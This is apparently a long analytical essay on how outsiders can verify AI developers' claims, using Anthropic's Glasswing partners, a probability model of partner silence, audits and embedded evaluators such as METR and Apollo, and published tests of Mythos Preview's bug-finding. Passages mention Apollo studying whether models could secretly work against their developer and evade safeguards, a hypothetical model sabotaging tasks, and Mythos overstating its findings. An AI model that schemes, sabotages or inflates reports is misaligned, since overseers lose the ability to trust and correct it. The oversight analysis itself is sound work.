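Some pressures apply even to partners that own no shares. flyingpenguin points to the usage credits. Anthropic pledged $104 million at launch, of which $4 million was cash for open-source security organisations and $100 million was free use of the model that the partners were supposed to be judging. The post calls this a "reverse sales pitch". Spread evenly over the first 50 partners, the credits come to $2 million each. That might matter to a small software foundation, but it is hard to believe that Microsoft or JPMorgan would keep quiet about a fraud for that amount.

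Continued access is worth much more. Partners can repair their products before attackers or competitors get a similar tool, and each new model renews the advantage. A firm that publicly embarrassed Anthropic couldn't be sure of getting the next one. Anthropic chooses the partners and can narrow or withdraw access, so it can discourage public criticism without threatening anybody. A confidentiality term in every partner's contract would also discourage such criticism.

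A factor that quiets all partners at once is a common cause of silence. It is easy to add to the earlier calculation. Let g be the probability that such a cause is at work. If it is, everyone stays silent for certain. If it is not, which has probability 1 − g, the n partners decide independently, and each exposes a false claim with probability q. The probability that nobody exposes a false claim is then:

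P(silence | claim is false) = g + (1 − g)(1 − q)ⁿ

With n = 50, q = 0.1 and an even chance of a common cause (g = 0.5), the probability that every partner stays silent about a false claim is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9⁵⁰. Since 0.9⁵⁰ is about 0.005, this comes to about 0.503. If nobody ever contradicts a true claim, the reader multiplies the prior odds of 0.25 by 0.503 and gets about 0.126, or an 11% probability that the claim is false. Without the common cause, the same 50 silent partners brought that probability down to 0.1%.

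The table shows the probability that the claim is false after every partner has stayed silent, with a starting suspicion of 20% and q = 0.1 throughout.

| Chance of a common cause (g) | 11 partners | 50 partners | 200 partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7% | 0.1% | under 0.001% |
| 0.1 | 9% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| 0.5 | 14% | 11.2% | 11.1% |
| 0.9 | 19% | 18.4% | 18.4% |

If there is any real chance of a common cause, adding partners soon stops helping. As n grows, (1 − q)ⁿ shrinks towards zero and the probability of silence approaches g, so the odds that the claim is false can never fall below the prior odds times g. With g = 0.5, expanding Glasswing from 50 partners to 200 lowers the probability that the claim is false by only about a tenth of a percentage point. With 50 partners, even a 10% chance of a common cause makes the odds that the claim is false more than twenty times higher than if the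 partners were certainly independent.

Nobody has measured g, and 0.5 is only an illustration. The value of g also depends on what the developer has done. Fear of losing access might keep every partner quiet about a disappointing false-alarm rate, but it probably would not keep 200 organisations quiet about a model that did not work at all. A common cause of silence is a bigger problem when the exaggeration is moderate, because a partner then gains less by speaking up.

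### Partners with opposing interests

Defenders of partner access can answer, as spor did, that some partners are Anthropic's rivals. Anthropic told investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors".

That sentence supports both sides. Google has so many ties to Anthropic that an outsider cannot tell whether it would gain or lose overall by exposing an exaggeration, and so cannot infer much from its silence. Apple might be a better witness, since none of these sources shows it has a comparable tie.

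Public bodies such as NATO and ENISA are more promising sources than companies, because they don't profit when Anthropic's shares rise and they have members to warn. But they may have signed the same terms as the other partners, and they too would be worse off without the model, so they may not be free to speak.

Even one such body would change the result a great deal if it really were unaffected by the common cause. If it has an even chance of publicly contradicting a false claim whatever the other partners do, then with 50 other partners and g = 0.5, adding it halves the probability that everyone stays silent about a false claim, from 0.503 to about 0.251. The chance that the claim is false, given that silence, falls from 11% to 6%. Adding 150 ordinary partners instead would barely change either figure. A developer that wants to be believed would therefore gain more by freeing one competent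 partner from its obligations than by recruiting a hundred more on the usual terms.

### Whether someone else should have made the announcement

Some people in AI safety believed Anthropic's warnings but thought it had delivered them badly. They considered the public's suspicion reasonable. Companies rarely give up revenue for ethical reasons, so someone with no special knowledge of Anthropic will assume that a glossy website about a model too dangerous to sell is marketing. To believe otherwise, that person would first have to accept that Anthropic is an unusual company.

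On this view, Anthropic should have arranged the partnerships without a publicity campaign and let the UK's AI Security Institute, which had tested Mythos Preview, publish its results as it does for other models. Critics of the launch treated the institute's analysis with more respect than Anthropic's. Others wanted better evidence in Anthropic's own documents, such as tests of rival companies' models for comparison.

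The objections were mostly practical. Anthropic had to announce the model somehow, and if it had stayed quiet, leaks might have set off rumours and the same accusations of hype. This was a real risk by April, since there had been a leak in March. Some doubted that a different messenger would have persuaded anyone, since people who distrust AI companies often suspect the nonprofits testing their models of colluding with the companies. Others thought the general public was the wrong audience to worry about, because security teams and governments were the ones who needed the warning. They thought a company that finds a danger in its product should report it before it has proof that would satisfy everyone.

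This last point is a strong defence of announcing early, but it does not explain why the announcement had to include partners' praise. Anthropic chose which partners to quote and published their words on its own page, so it could have left out a lukewarm firm. If the institute had made the announcement, it would have decided which results to include. It would still have depended on Anthropic for access to the model, but readers would have had less reason to wonder what was left out.

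Several sceptics also wanted to take the decision away from the company. A friend who read Marcus's draft told him that outsiders cannot distinguish real concern from fear used as marketing, so governments need to oversee releases. Schneier and Lie called for independent audits, paid access for academic and civil-society researchers, and a legal duty to publish overall performance figures. Those figures would have answered their question about false alarms without a partner having to volunteer the number.

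## The view that only assessors with inside access can verify

Some people think a developer's claims can be verified only by people whose job is to check them, who can see the developer's internal records, and who have said publicly that they will report. On this view, Glasswing's defenders and sceptics are both looking to the wrong people for verification.

An evaluator's promise to report matters as well as its access. If it announces a review and then publishes nothing, people ask what happened, but nobody notices when a partner company says nothing about a model.

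A clean report from such an evaluator can also be stronger evidence than silence from many partners. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a developer is hiding a serious problem, and an evaluator with inside access would find and disclose such a problem 70% of the time. A clean report then lowers the chance of a hidden problem to about 7%. In the earlier example of concealment, silence from 50 partners lowered it only to 19%. The 70% is a guess, and the real rate depends on what the developer lets the evaluator see.

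### What an audit would involve

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) set out the most detailed version of this view in January, three months before Glasswing. It defines a frontier AI audit as a rigorous outside check in which auditors verify a developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks require "deep, secure access to non-public information".

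The audit covers the whole company because a model can cause harm there even if nobody outside uses it. The paper also anticipates programmes like Glasswing. It notes that developers might use some dangerous systems only internally or give them only to certain customers, in which case tests of public products would reveal less.

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much an audit takes on trust:

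- At **AAL-1**, the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mainly judge a particular system. The paper recommends this as a baseline for frontier AI generally.
- At **AAL-2**, they see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and look at risks across the company. This is the near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
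- At **AAL-3** and **AAL-4**, they take still less for granted. At the top level they could rule out significant deception by the company. Neither level is feasible yet.

The access grows with the level and scope of the audit. It can include the inner workings of models, training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. For the most sensitive material, a few auditors might read documents on site under a strict confidentiality agreement, or an AI system might summarise records that the company won't hand over.

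According to the paper, no audit available today can rule out that a developer is deliberately deceiving its auditors. Audits can still catch mistakes and slanted summaries, and make a lie harder to sustain. The paper's 48 authors also include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, three organisations that now do this kind of work for developers. They know the subject well, but their employers stand to gain if auditing becomes standard.

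### What one evaluator learned as its access grew

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models. It examined Anthropic's models and reports several times in 2026 under different terms, which gives some idea of how much access matters.

In June, METR (2026) evaluated Mythos 5 mainly by sending it tasks over the internet, much as a partner would. It used 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that every public model METR had previously evaluated had failed. The tasks were too easy to show the upper limit of Mythos 5's abilities. METR judged the model to be roughly on trend, partly based on a small amount of extra information from Anthropic. If specialists with black-box access could not find the limit of a model's abilities, a bank focused on fixing its own software is unlikely to.

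For Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) received scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, an interview with an Anthropic staff member, and ten business days to test the model. This was much more information, but most of it came from Anthropic, which could also edit the published summary.

METR's review of Anthropic's February risk report shows what internal documents can add. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the [evidence from inside the company] that this argument relied on: test suites, monitoring for signs of faster research and a staff survey.

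METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a "no", an error that a partner company could not have caught without seeing the survey. METR also found that the survey was too small and too loosely worded to show much. It called the evidence inadequate but agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, partly because its own later tests supported it.

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

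On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed going further in an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". He asked every frontier developer to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. The evaluators would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks, and said Anthropic would start without waiting for its rivals. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said at the time that he supported the idea.

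Anthropic named its first partner in the effort six days later. Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, would test models and their safeguards and assess whether the models behave as intended. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) said each company expected to invest $1 billion or more over five years. It also acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

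METR came next, and by mid-October six of its staff were working in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors. Evaluators would see that material and give the public their reasoned conclusions. Anthropic also wrote that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. That would rule out Amazon and Google, two of the most prominent Glasswing partners, because both hold equity in Anthropic.

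OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has a defined project. Apollo is sending six people for four months to examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company, and whether its safeguards would catch them. It will check four claims, including that training did not reward such behaviour and that models have not attempted it during internal use. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire will study what happens inside the models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

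The newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement does not meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI gives each assessor what its evaluation needs, whereas an employee can pursue a concern across teams. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling an accord with the White House and did not mention the pledge, which Mowshowitz took as a sign that the company was retreating from it. He also thought Goodfire's role looked a lot like contract work.

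His objection matters most when a developer wants to hide something. An assessor with a fixed project can answer the question in its contract well, but the developer could leave what it is hiding out of that question. Even so, a narrow project with access to training records lets an assessor check much more than a partner's account does.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic's research

The most substantial result so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR asked whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any speed-up came from AI helping with the research. If AI systems help build better ones, each improvement could speed up the next until the company can no longer control the results.

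METR's work took eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, and the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 employees. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR's list of the data it saw, which included benchmark scores for internal models, training metrics, the computing power used in each kind of training, and forecasts for a future model. METR also learned when each model became available to most employees, so it could place unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones.

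Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models, as Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.

METR's main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that the scores of successive models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

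That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other reasonable assumptions, such as a different spread of difficulty among the benchmark tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. METR thought Anthropic's earlier scores might have understated the company's progress, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models.

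Most of the METR team concluded from the combined evidence that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the speedup were near 1.3 times or 3 times. The conclusion applies to well-specified tasks, whose results are easy to grade, and may not hold for messier work.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of it by October 2026, though other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher thought hiring was the biggest cause. In informal polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but METR treated this as very loose evidence. Even when staff can set up an experiment in an afternoon, they may still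 have to wait for a training run.

Readers cannot check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It acknowledged that readers would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

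### The August risk report

METR also compared Anthropic's public statements with what it had written privately. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, described AI as making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) repeated this for investors.

Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just under two, and it thought that figure was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two", and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

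METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but says those models might already have crossed the early warning threshold for this risk.

The public statement was literally true, since 1.97 is less than two, but Anthropic left out its own doubt on a question where that doubt was important. Sceptics complained of similar flattering emphasis at the Glasswing launch, though here the emphasis made progress look slower and the situation therefore safer.

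### Why no partner could have found this

A partner with Mythos Preview could study that one model in as much detail as it liked, but to measure the pace of Anthropic's research, it would also have needed scores and dates for models that the company had never given it. Mowshowitz pointed out that someone looking only at public models could argue that there had been one jump at Mythos and no lasting change in speed. The scores of the newer internal models made that explanation much harder to defend.

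Outsiders knew such a model existed because Anthropic had disclosed it in the risk report. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported in August that the company had built a model more capable than Mythos 5.

Amazon and Google sell Anthropic computing power and may know roughly how much it uses. But even a complete record of those sales would not have revealed the cause, because METR ruled out growth in training compute as the explanation. A partner would also have had to read the private report to notice that the public one understated the acceleration. For this claim, q is effectively zero, so a reader learns nothing from the partners' silence.

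Mowshowitz was not very surprised by METR's result, since the companies had been saying that AI was speeding up their work, but he noted that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. People who already trusted Anthropic's warnings may have learned little from the assessment, but it gave everyone else a reason to believe those warnings that did not come only from Anthropic.

### Objections to relying on evaluators

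Four days after Amodei's essay, Gyges (2026) published *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and answered "No". Gyges argued that METR was too close to Anthropic and had too few staff, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had. METR had disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges wrote that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to step aside.

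Gyges is right about authority, since Anthropic can end METR's visit, while a bank cannot dismiss its government supervisor. But METR's record on independence is better than the objection suggests, because it has publicly contradicted Anthropic at least twice. The contradiction over the miscounted survey answer is more impressive than the August finding because it had no appeal to investors. The August finding was awkward for a company that had called for slower progress, but Anthropic was about to sell shares, and investors may like to hear that its models are improving twice as fast.

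An assessor's income can also create a conflict of interest. METR is funded by donations and accepts no fees from developers, though it does take free access and tokens. Accenture, a commercial partner, earns money by helping companies adopt AI, so a damning report on a popular model could hurt its main business. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and observe cooling-off periods when they move to or from the industry. They also propose standard terms, so that developers cannot shop around for a lenient auditor, and a body that can revoke bad auditors' accreditation.

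Good rules would not increase the number of qualified evaluators. METR now works at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and has run pilot assessments with Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. If one small organisation makes the same mistake at every developer, there may be nobody else with the access to correct it. Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, told the press that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. The money from Anthropic and Accenture may help train more evaluators, but probably not quickly.

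Trade secrets are harder to deal with, because the most revealing evidence is often what a competitor would most like to have. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them as necessary to protect trade secrets. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a redacted report and giving the full one to the company's board and sometimes to regulators. Mowshowitz endorsed a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Either approach would let someone other than the developer and its chosen evaluator judge whether the redactions were reasonable.

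The terms can also vary widely between reviews. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked from the internal report alone for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, but when a company holds a veto, a reader who sees no review cannot tell whether the evaluators found nothing or the company stopped them. Readers face the same problem when a partner company stays silent.

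Finally, METR's conclusions about unreleased models depend on scores that Anthropic supplied. A determined fraud might have fooled METR, but it would have been much riskier for Anthropic than leaving a sentence out of a public report. Anthropic would have had to invent a consistent set of scores, dates and training records and hope that none of the roughly 15 employees interviewed contradicted them.

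### What partners can add

Partners have far more people than any evaluator; METR's assessment occupied only two or three at a time. Partners also use the models on real systems that no evaluator could reproduce, such as a hospital's software or a bank's payment network, and may run into failures that nobody thought to test for. They also keep using a model after a review ends. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its systems.

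Some partners also compete with the developer, which gives them a commercial reason to expose a weak model. Evaluators lack that motive, and they need the developer's cooperation to get access again.

An evaluator could collect results from the partners. It might ask fifty firms how many of the flaws that Mythos reported in their code turned out to be false alarms, and publish the overall rate without naming the firms. Schneier and Lie wanted that figure in April. No firm would have to criticise Anthropic publicly, so fear of losing access would matter less. The partners' contracts would have to allow this, and the evaluator would still learn only about models that the partners had used.

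## Which claims a partner can test with the model in hand

The first condition is that partners can tell when a claim is false. Claude Mythos Preview is a good case for examining this because several organisations tried the model on real software or on their own tests and published the results. Some were Glasswing partners, others had access on different terms, and one never used the model directly.

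### The April claims and Anthropic's follow-up

Anthropic's main claim in April was that Mythos Preview had found thousands of high- and critical-severity flaws. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model found them. Anthropic's researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated machine and asked the model to find a security flaw. Many copies of the model worked in parallel on different files, and a final copy reviewed each report and discarded the trivial ones. Security contractors checked 198 of the reports and gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of them and a rating within one level in 98%.

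The figure of "thousands" was therefore an extrapolation from a reviewed sample. Carlini and colleagues wrote that they could not be certain how severe the unreviewed flaws were, but that thousands would be of high or critical severity if the sample was typical.

April's sample somewhat overstated how often reviewers agree with the model's severity ratings. On 22 May, Anthropic reported on its scans of more than 1,000 open-source projects, in which the model had rated 6,202 findings as high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, had assessed 1,752 of these. They judged 90.6% to be real flaws but only 62.4% to be high or critical. This means about 69% of the real flaws received one of the top two ratings, compared with at least 89% at April's rate of agreement. One possible reason for the difference is that Anthropic had sent its most severe findings to the contractors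 first.

The claim of thousands of flaws still held, because 62.4% of 6,202 is nearly 3,900 in open-source software alone. No partner could have checked that total, since most of the flaws were in other people's code. But a partner with a few hundred findings of its own could have noticed that the model rated too many of them as severe.

### What Glasswing partners found

Cloudflare, a company that protects and speeds up websites, ran the model on more than fifty of its own code repositories. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing: what Mythos showed us* (2026) describes the harness, the software that gives a model tasks and tools and collects the results. About fifty copies of the model worked at once, each looking for one kind of attack in one part of the code. A separate copy with different instructions then tried to disprove each finding.

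Cloudflare called Mythos Preview "a real step forward". Other leading models in the same harness found many of the same bugs but tended to stop before establishing whether an attacker could use them. Mythos Preview could combine several minor flaws into one serious attack and write a program that proved the attack worked. According to Anthropic, Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity, and its team thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers.

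Tenable's *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview* gives a less favourable assessment, based on a month in which eleven of the security company's experts spent over 500 hours and 40 billion tokens on the model. They found it very capable in expert hands, but its output was noisy and only a fraction of its findings were real exposures. When they repeated a test with the same prompt, the number of findings and their severity ratings varied by up to 30%. Tenable concluded that conventional scanning tools should remain the core of a security programme. It sells such tools and so has an interest in that conclusion, but anyone with access to the model could check the 30% figure.

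The eleven launch partners published less that a reader can use. In June, the research group Epoch AI collected the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The paper cites Amazon Web Services, which said the model was better than earlier ones and helped it strengthen well-tested code, and Palo Alto Networks, which said it had done a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks. Palo Alto Networks was describing several frontier models, including OpenAI's, so readers cannot credit the whole gain to Mythos.

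### What other testers found

The most detailed results came from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Anthropic lists Mozilla with its external testers, though Epoch AI counts it as a Glasswing partner. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that engineers had each copy of the model search one file and build a test case that triggered any flaw it suspected. These test cases removed most of the speculation that had made earlier AI bug reports useless.

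Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Including bugs found by other methods, it fixed 423 security bugs that month, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. It also published twelve of the bug reports early so that others could judge them.

A high rating from Mozilla means an attacker could trigger the flaw through normal use, such as a visit to a web page. Mozilla bases the rating on the kind of crash and does not usually build an attack to confirm it. Because Firefox has several layers of defence, an attacker would generally need to combine a few such flaws to take over a computer. The 271 flaws are good evidence that the model finds real bugs, but they don't show how many of those bugs an attacker could have used.

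XBOW, which sells automated security testing, had early access to Mythos Preview because Anthropic asked for its help in assessing the model. *Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026) describes a benchmark of open-source web applications, each frozen at a version with a known flaw. The model had to find a working exploit for the flaw within 80 actions. Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Claude Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when both models could read the source code.

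XBOW also found that Mythos Preview was worse than Opus 4.6 at judging whether a script was safe to run against a customer's site, answering correctly 77.8% of the time compared with 81.2%. Mythos Preview often followed the wording of the rules but missed their purpose. Ziegler added that it tended to overstate the practical importance of its findings, which fits the drop in severity agreement between April and May.

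The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether Mythos Preview could attack whole networks. Its main test was a cyber range, a simulated company network where a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. No earlier model had completed it. Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps, while Opus 4.6 averaged 16. It failed a second range based on industrial control systems. Neither range had human defenders or penalized the model for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended company.

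### One flaw in curl

Daniel Stenberg, the curl developer whose experience Willison had cited, was unimpressed. Anthropic offered open-source projects access through the Linux Foundation, and Stenberg signed the contract but never received access, so someone who had the model scanned curl for him. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026) wrote that the report covered 178,000 lines of code and listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After some hours of work, his team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability and judged another to be an ordinary bug and the other three false alarms. The report also described about twenty ordinary bugs, few of them wrongly.

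Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was "primarily marketing". Other AI tools had led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, so he saw no sign that Mythos was much better. He acknowledged that the earlier tools had easier bugs to find and that curl was only one project.

Epoch AI inferred from this that earlier tools seemed to have found every curl vulnerability that Mythos Preview could have, but later events make that doubtful. Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, announced that one October release would fix 22 security flaws. Some of these may be newer than the May scan, but the scan probably missed others. One scan by an unnamed person with an unknown budget is weak evidence of how much the model could have found.

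### Whether small models could do the same

AISLE, a startup that sells its own AI system for finding security flaws, disputed that Mythos was special. Shortly after the launch, Fort reported in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that small, cheap models that anyone can download reproduced much of Mythos's analysis when given some of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Fort concluded that the advantage lay in the system around a model. This was the disputed experiment that Newport and Schneier relied on.

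Readers soon objected that AISLE had isolated the relevant code first. Mythos had searched entire programs, while the small models received a short passage containing the flaw. In the discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, one commenter compared searching a whole program to finding a needle in a haystack, and examining the short passage to telling a needle from a single straw.

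AISLE's results on corrected code support that objection. AISLE showed the models a serious flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system used on servers, and then the repaired code. *Jagged Capabilities Defy Smooth Scaling*, a summary of the work, reports that every model spotted the flaw in all three runs, but only GPT-OSS-120b cleared the repaired code every time. The commenter counted 18 correct detections out of 18 on the flawed code, the same score a program that always answered "vulnerable" would get, and 12 false alarms out of 18 on the repaired code.

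That false-alarm rate would make a search of a large program nearly useless. If one passage in a thousand contained a real flaw and a model wrongly flagged two-thirds of the sound ones, it would produce about 670 false alarms for each real flaw. The rate on ordinary code may be lower, since repaired code is an unusually hard test because it looks almost identical to the flawed version.

AISLE then tried the harder task of finding bugs without being pointed to them. In *System Over Model*, Fort described a simple scanner that sent the entire core of FreeBSD and OpenBSD to cheap models piece by piece. Fort reported that it found real bugs, and in AISLE's published results, two small models each detected the FreeBSD flaw in two of three trials. A researcher who blogs as clearbluejar tried to repeat this on part of FreeBSD using two models run locally. The scanner at first seemed to miss the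 flaw with both models, though clearbluejar later decided that the first explanation for this was wrong.

In June, Fort went further in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, saying that AISLE's system matched Mythos at finding unknown flaws and sometimes beat it. He cited findings that the software's maintainers had confirmed. This is a better kind of evidence than the first test, because nobody could have shown the models where to look for a flaw nobody knew about. The comparison is still between a specialised system and a general model, and AISLE profits if customers believe the result.

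AISLE's original test required only the details of flaws that Anthropic had made public, not access to Mythos, so an outsider who wasn't a partner could challenge the claim that Mythos had a unique ability to find flaws. But turning a flaw into a working attack is harder than finding it, and AISLE's early tests provide much less evidence about whether small models can build such attacks.

### How the claims fared after June

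Epoch AI published its review on 11 June, two days after the general release of Fable 5. The review combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model builds attacks, into one score. On that score, the version of Mythos Preview that Glasswing partners used was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Epoch AI considered the gain in building attacks clear.

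Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws. The number of high and critical flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing's usage credits had just paid for a lot of searching, and older models might also have found many more flaws with the same funding. Epoch AI thought Mythos Preview's real advantages were probably that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at picking out the serious flaws.

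By autumn, outside firms had reviewed far more of the findings. Anthropic's vulnerability disclosure dashboard showed that by 2 November its models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws in open-source software. The outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94.2% as real. Maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 that Anthropic had reported to them. These figures cover all Claude models, so they do not isolate Mythos. The dashboard also lists dozens of flaws with full public records that anyone can look up, including critical ones in the encryption libraries OpenSSL and wolfSSL.

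Curl's experience shows why the 94.2% figure should be interpreted with care. In November, Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* described 45 supposed vulnerabilities reported by a free Anthropic scanning service, which does not officially name the model it uses. The curl team found that 41 of the 45 (91%) were real problems, close to the firms' rate. But it considered only five of the 45 (11%) to be security vulnerabilities, all of low severity.

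Both percentages can be right, because the firms and the curl team were answering different questions. The dashboard counts a flaw as real even if the maintainer would never fix it, for instance because attackers cannot normally reach that code. Stenberg's team had also recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability. The 94.2% is easy to misread as the share of findings that maintainers would consider security problems, which was far lower, at least for curl. The figure also does not fully satisfy Schneier and Lie, who wanted the false-alarm rate before any filtering.

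### Sorting claims by whether a partner can test them

Partners can check some of a developer's claims in an afternoon but can never check others. The table sorts the main kinds of claims by what a partner with black-box access could do to test them. The examples come from the Mythos launch unless marked as hypothetical.

| Kind of claim | Example | What a partner can do |
|---|---|---|
| Performance on the partner's own work | The model finds serious flaws in real software | Run it and count the findings that hold up |
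| Ease of use | Engineers without security training got a working attack overnight | Give the same task to similar staff |
| Superiority to other models | Mythos Preview builds attacks far better than Opus 4.6 | Compare both on the same code with equal budgets |
| Totals across many organisations | Thousands of serious flaws | Check only the partner's own share |
| Rarity of bad behaviour | The model sabotages one task in 100,000 (hypothetical) | Combine a very large number of runs |
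| How the developer trained the model | Anthropic did not explicitly train it to hack | Nothing useful |
| What the developer keeps to itself | There is no stronger internal model (hypothetical) | Nothing useful |

A partner can test claims about its own work with a small sample. Suppose a developer says that 90% of a model's findings are real, when the true figure is 60%. The partner's security team checks twenty findings, which it would do anyway when triaging its own bugs, and accepts the claim if at least sixteen are real. It would accept this false claim only about 5% of the time, and it would accept the claim about 96% of the time if it were true.

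Most partners that use a model heavily would therefore notice a gross exaggeration of this kind. The earlier breakdown of q, the chance that a partner exposes a false claim, used an illustrative figure of one half for the chance of noticing. That chance is probably higher for this kind of claim, so if q is low, it must be because partners are unwilling or not free to speak.

A partner's result applies only to its own software. Mythos Preview found 271 flaws in Firefox and one in curl, and neither project would have learned much about the model's general ability from its own result. Judging that ability requires comparing results from many projects.

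### Comparing one model with another

A partner that adopts a new model usually changes other things at the same time. Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) quotes Mozilla's announcement, which mentions an earlier scan with Opus 4.6 that led to 22 fixes. Anthropic correctly presented the 271 found with Mythos as more than ten times as many. But after the first batch of bugs arrived, Mozilla built its own harness and ran it on many machines in parallel. It credited its success to both more capable models and "dramatically improved" techniques for using them. Nobody can tell from the two totals how much of the increase came from Mythos.

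Mythos scanned curl last, after other tools had removed the easy bugs, so any model in its position would have looked weak.

Cloudflare did better by running several models through the same harness, but the harness was not neutral because Cloudflare had used Mythos Preview to adapt it to that model's strengths. XBOW similarly noted that it had tuned the prompts in its script-safety test for a third model, Haiku 4.5, so Opus 4.6 was the fairer comparison for Mythos Preview.

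Taking cost into account can change which model ranks first. Anthropic quoted XBOW's finding that Mythos Preview had "absolutely unprecedented precision" per token. However, Ziegler expected the model to cost five times as much per token as an Opus model. XBOW could let a cheaper model try for longer for the same money, and at equal cost Mythos Preview was not the best on XBOW's benchmarks. Anthropic's summary left this out, and readers know about it because XBOW published its own account.

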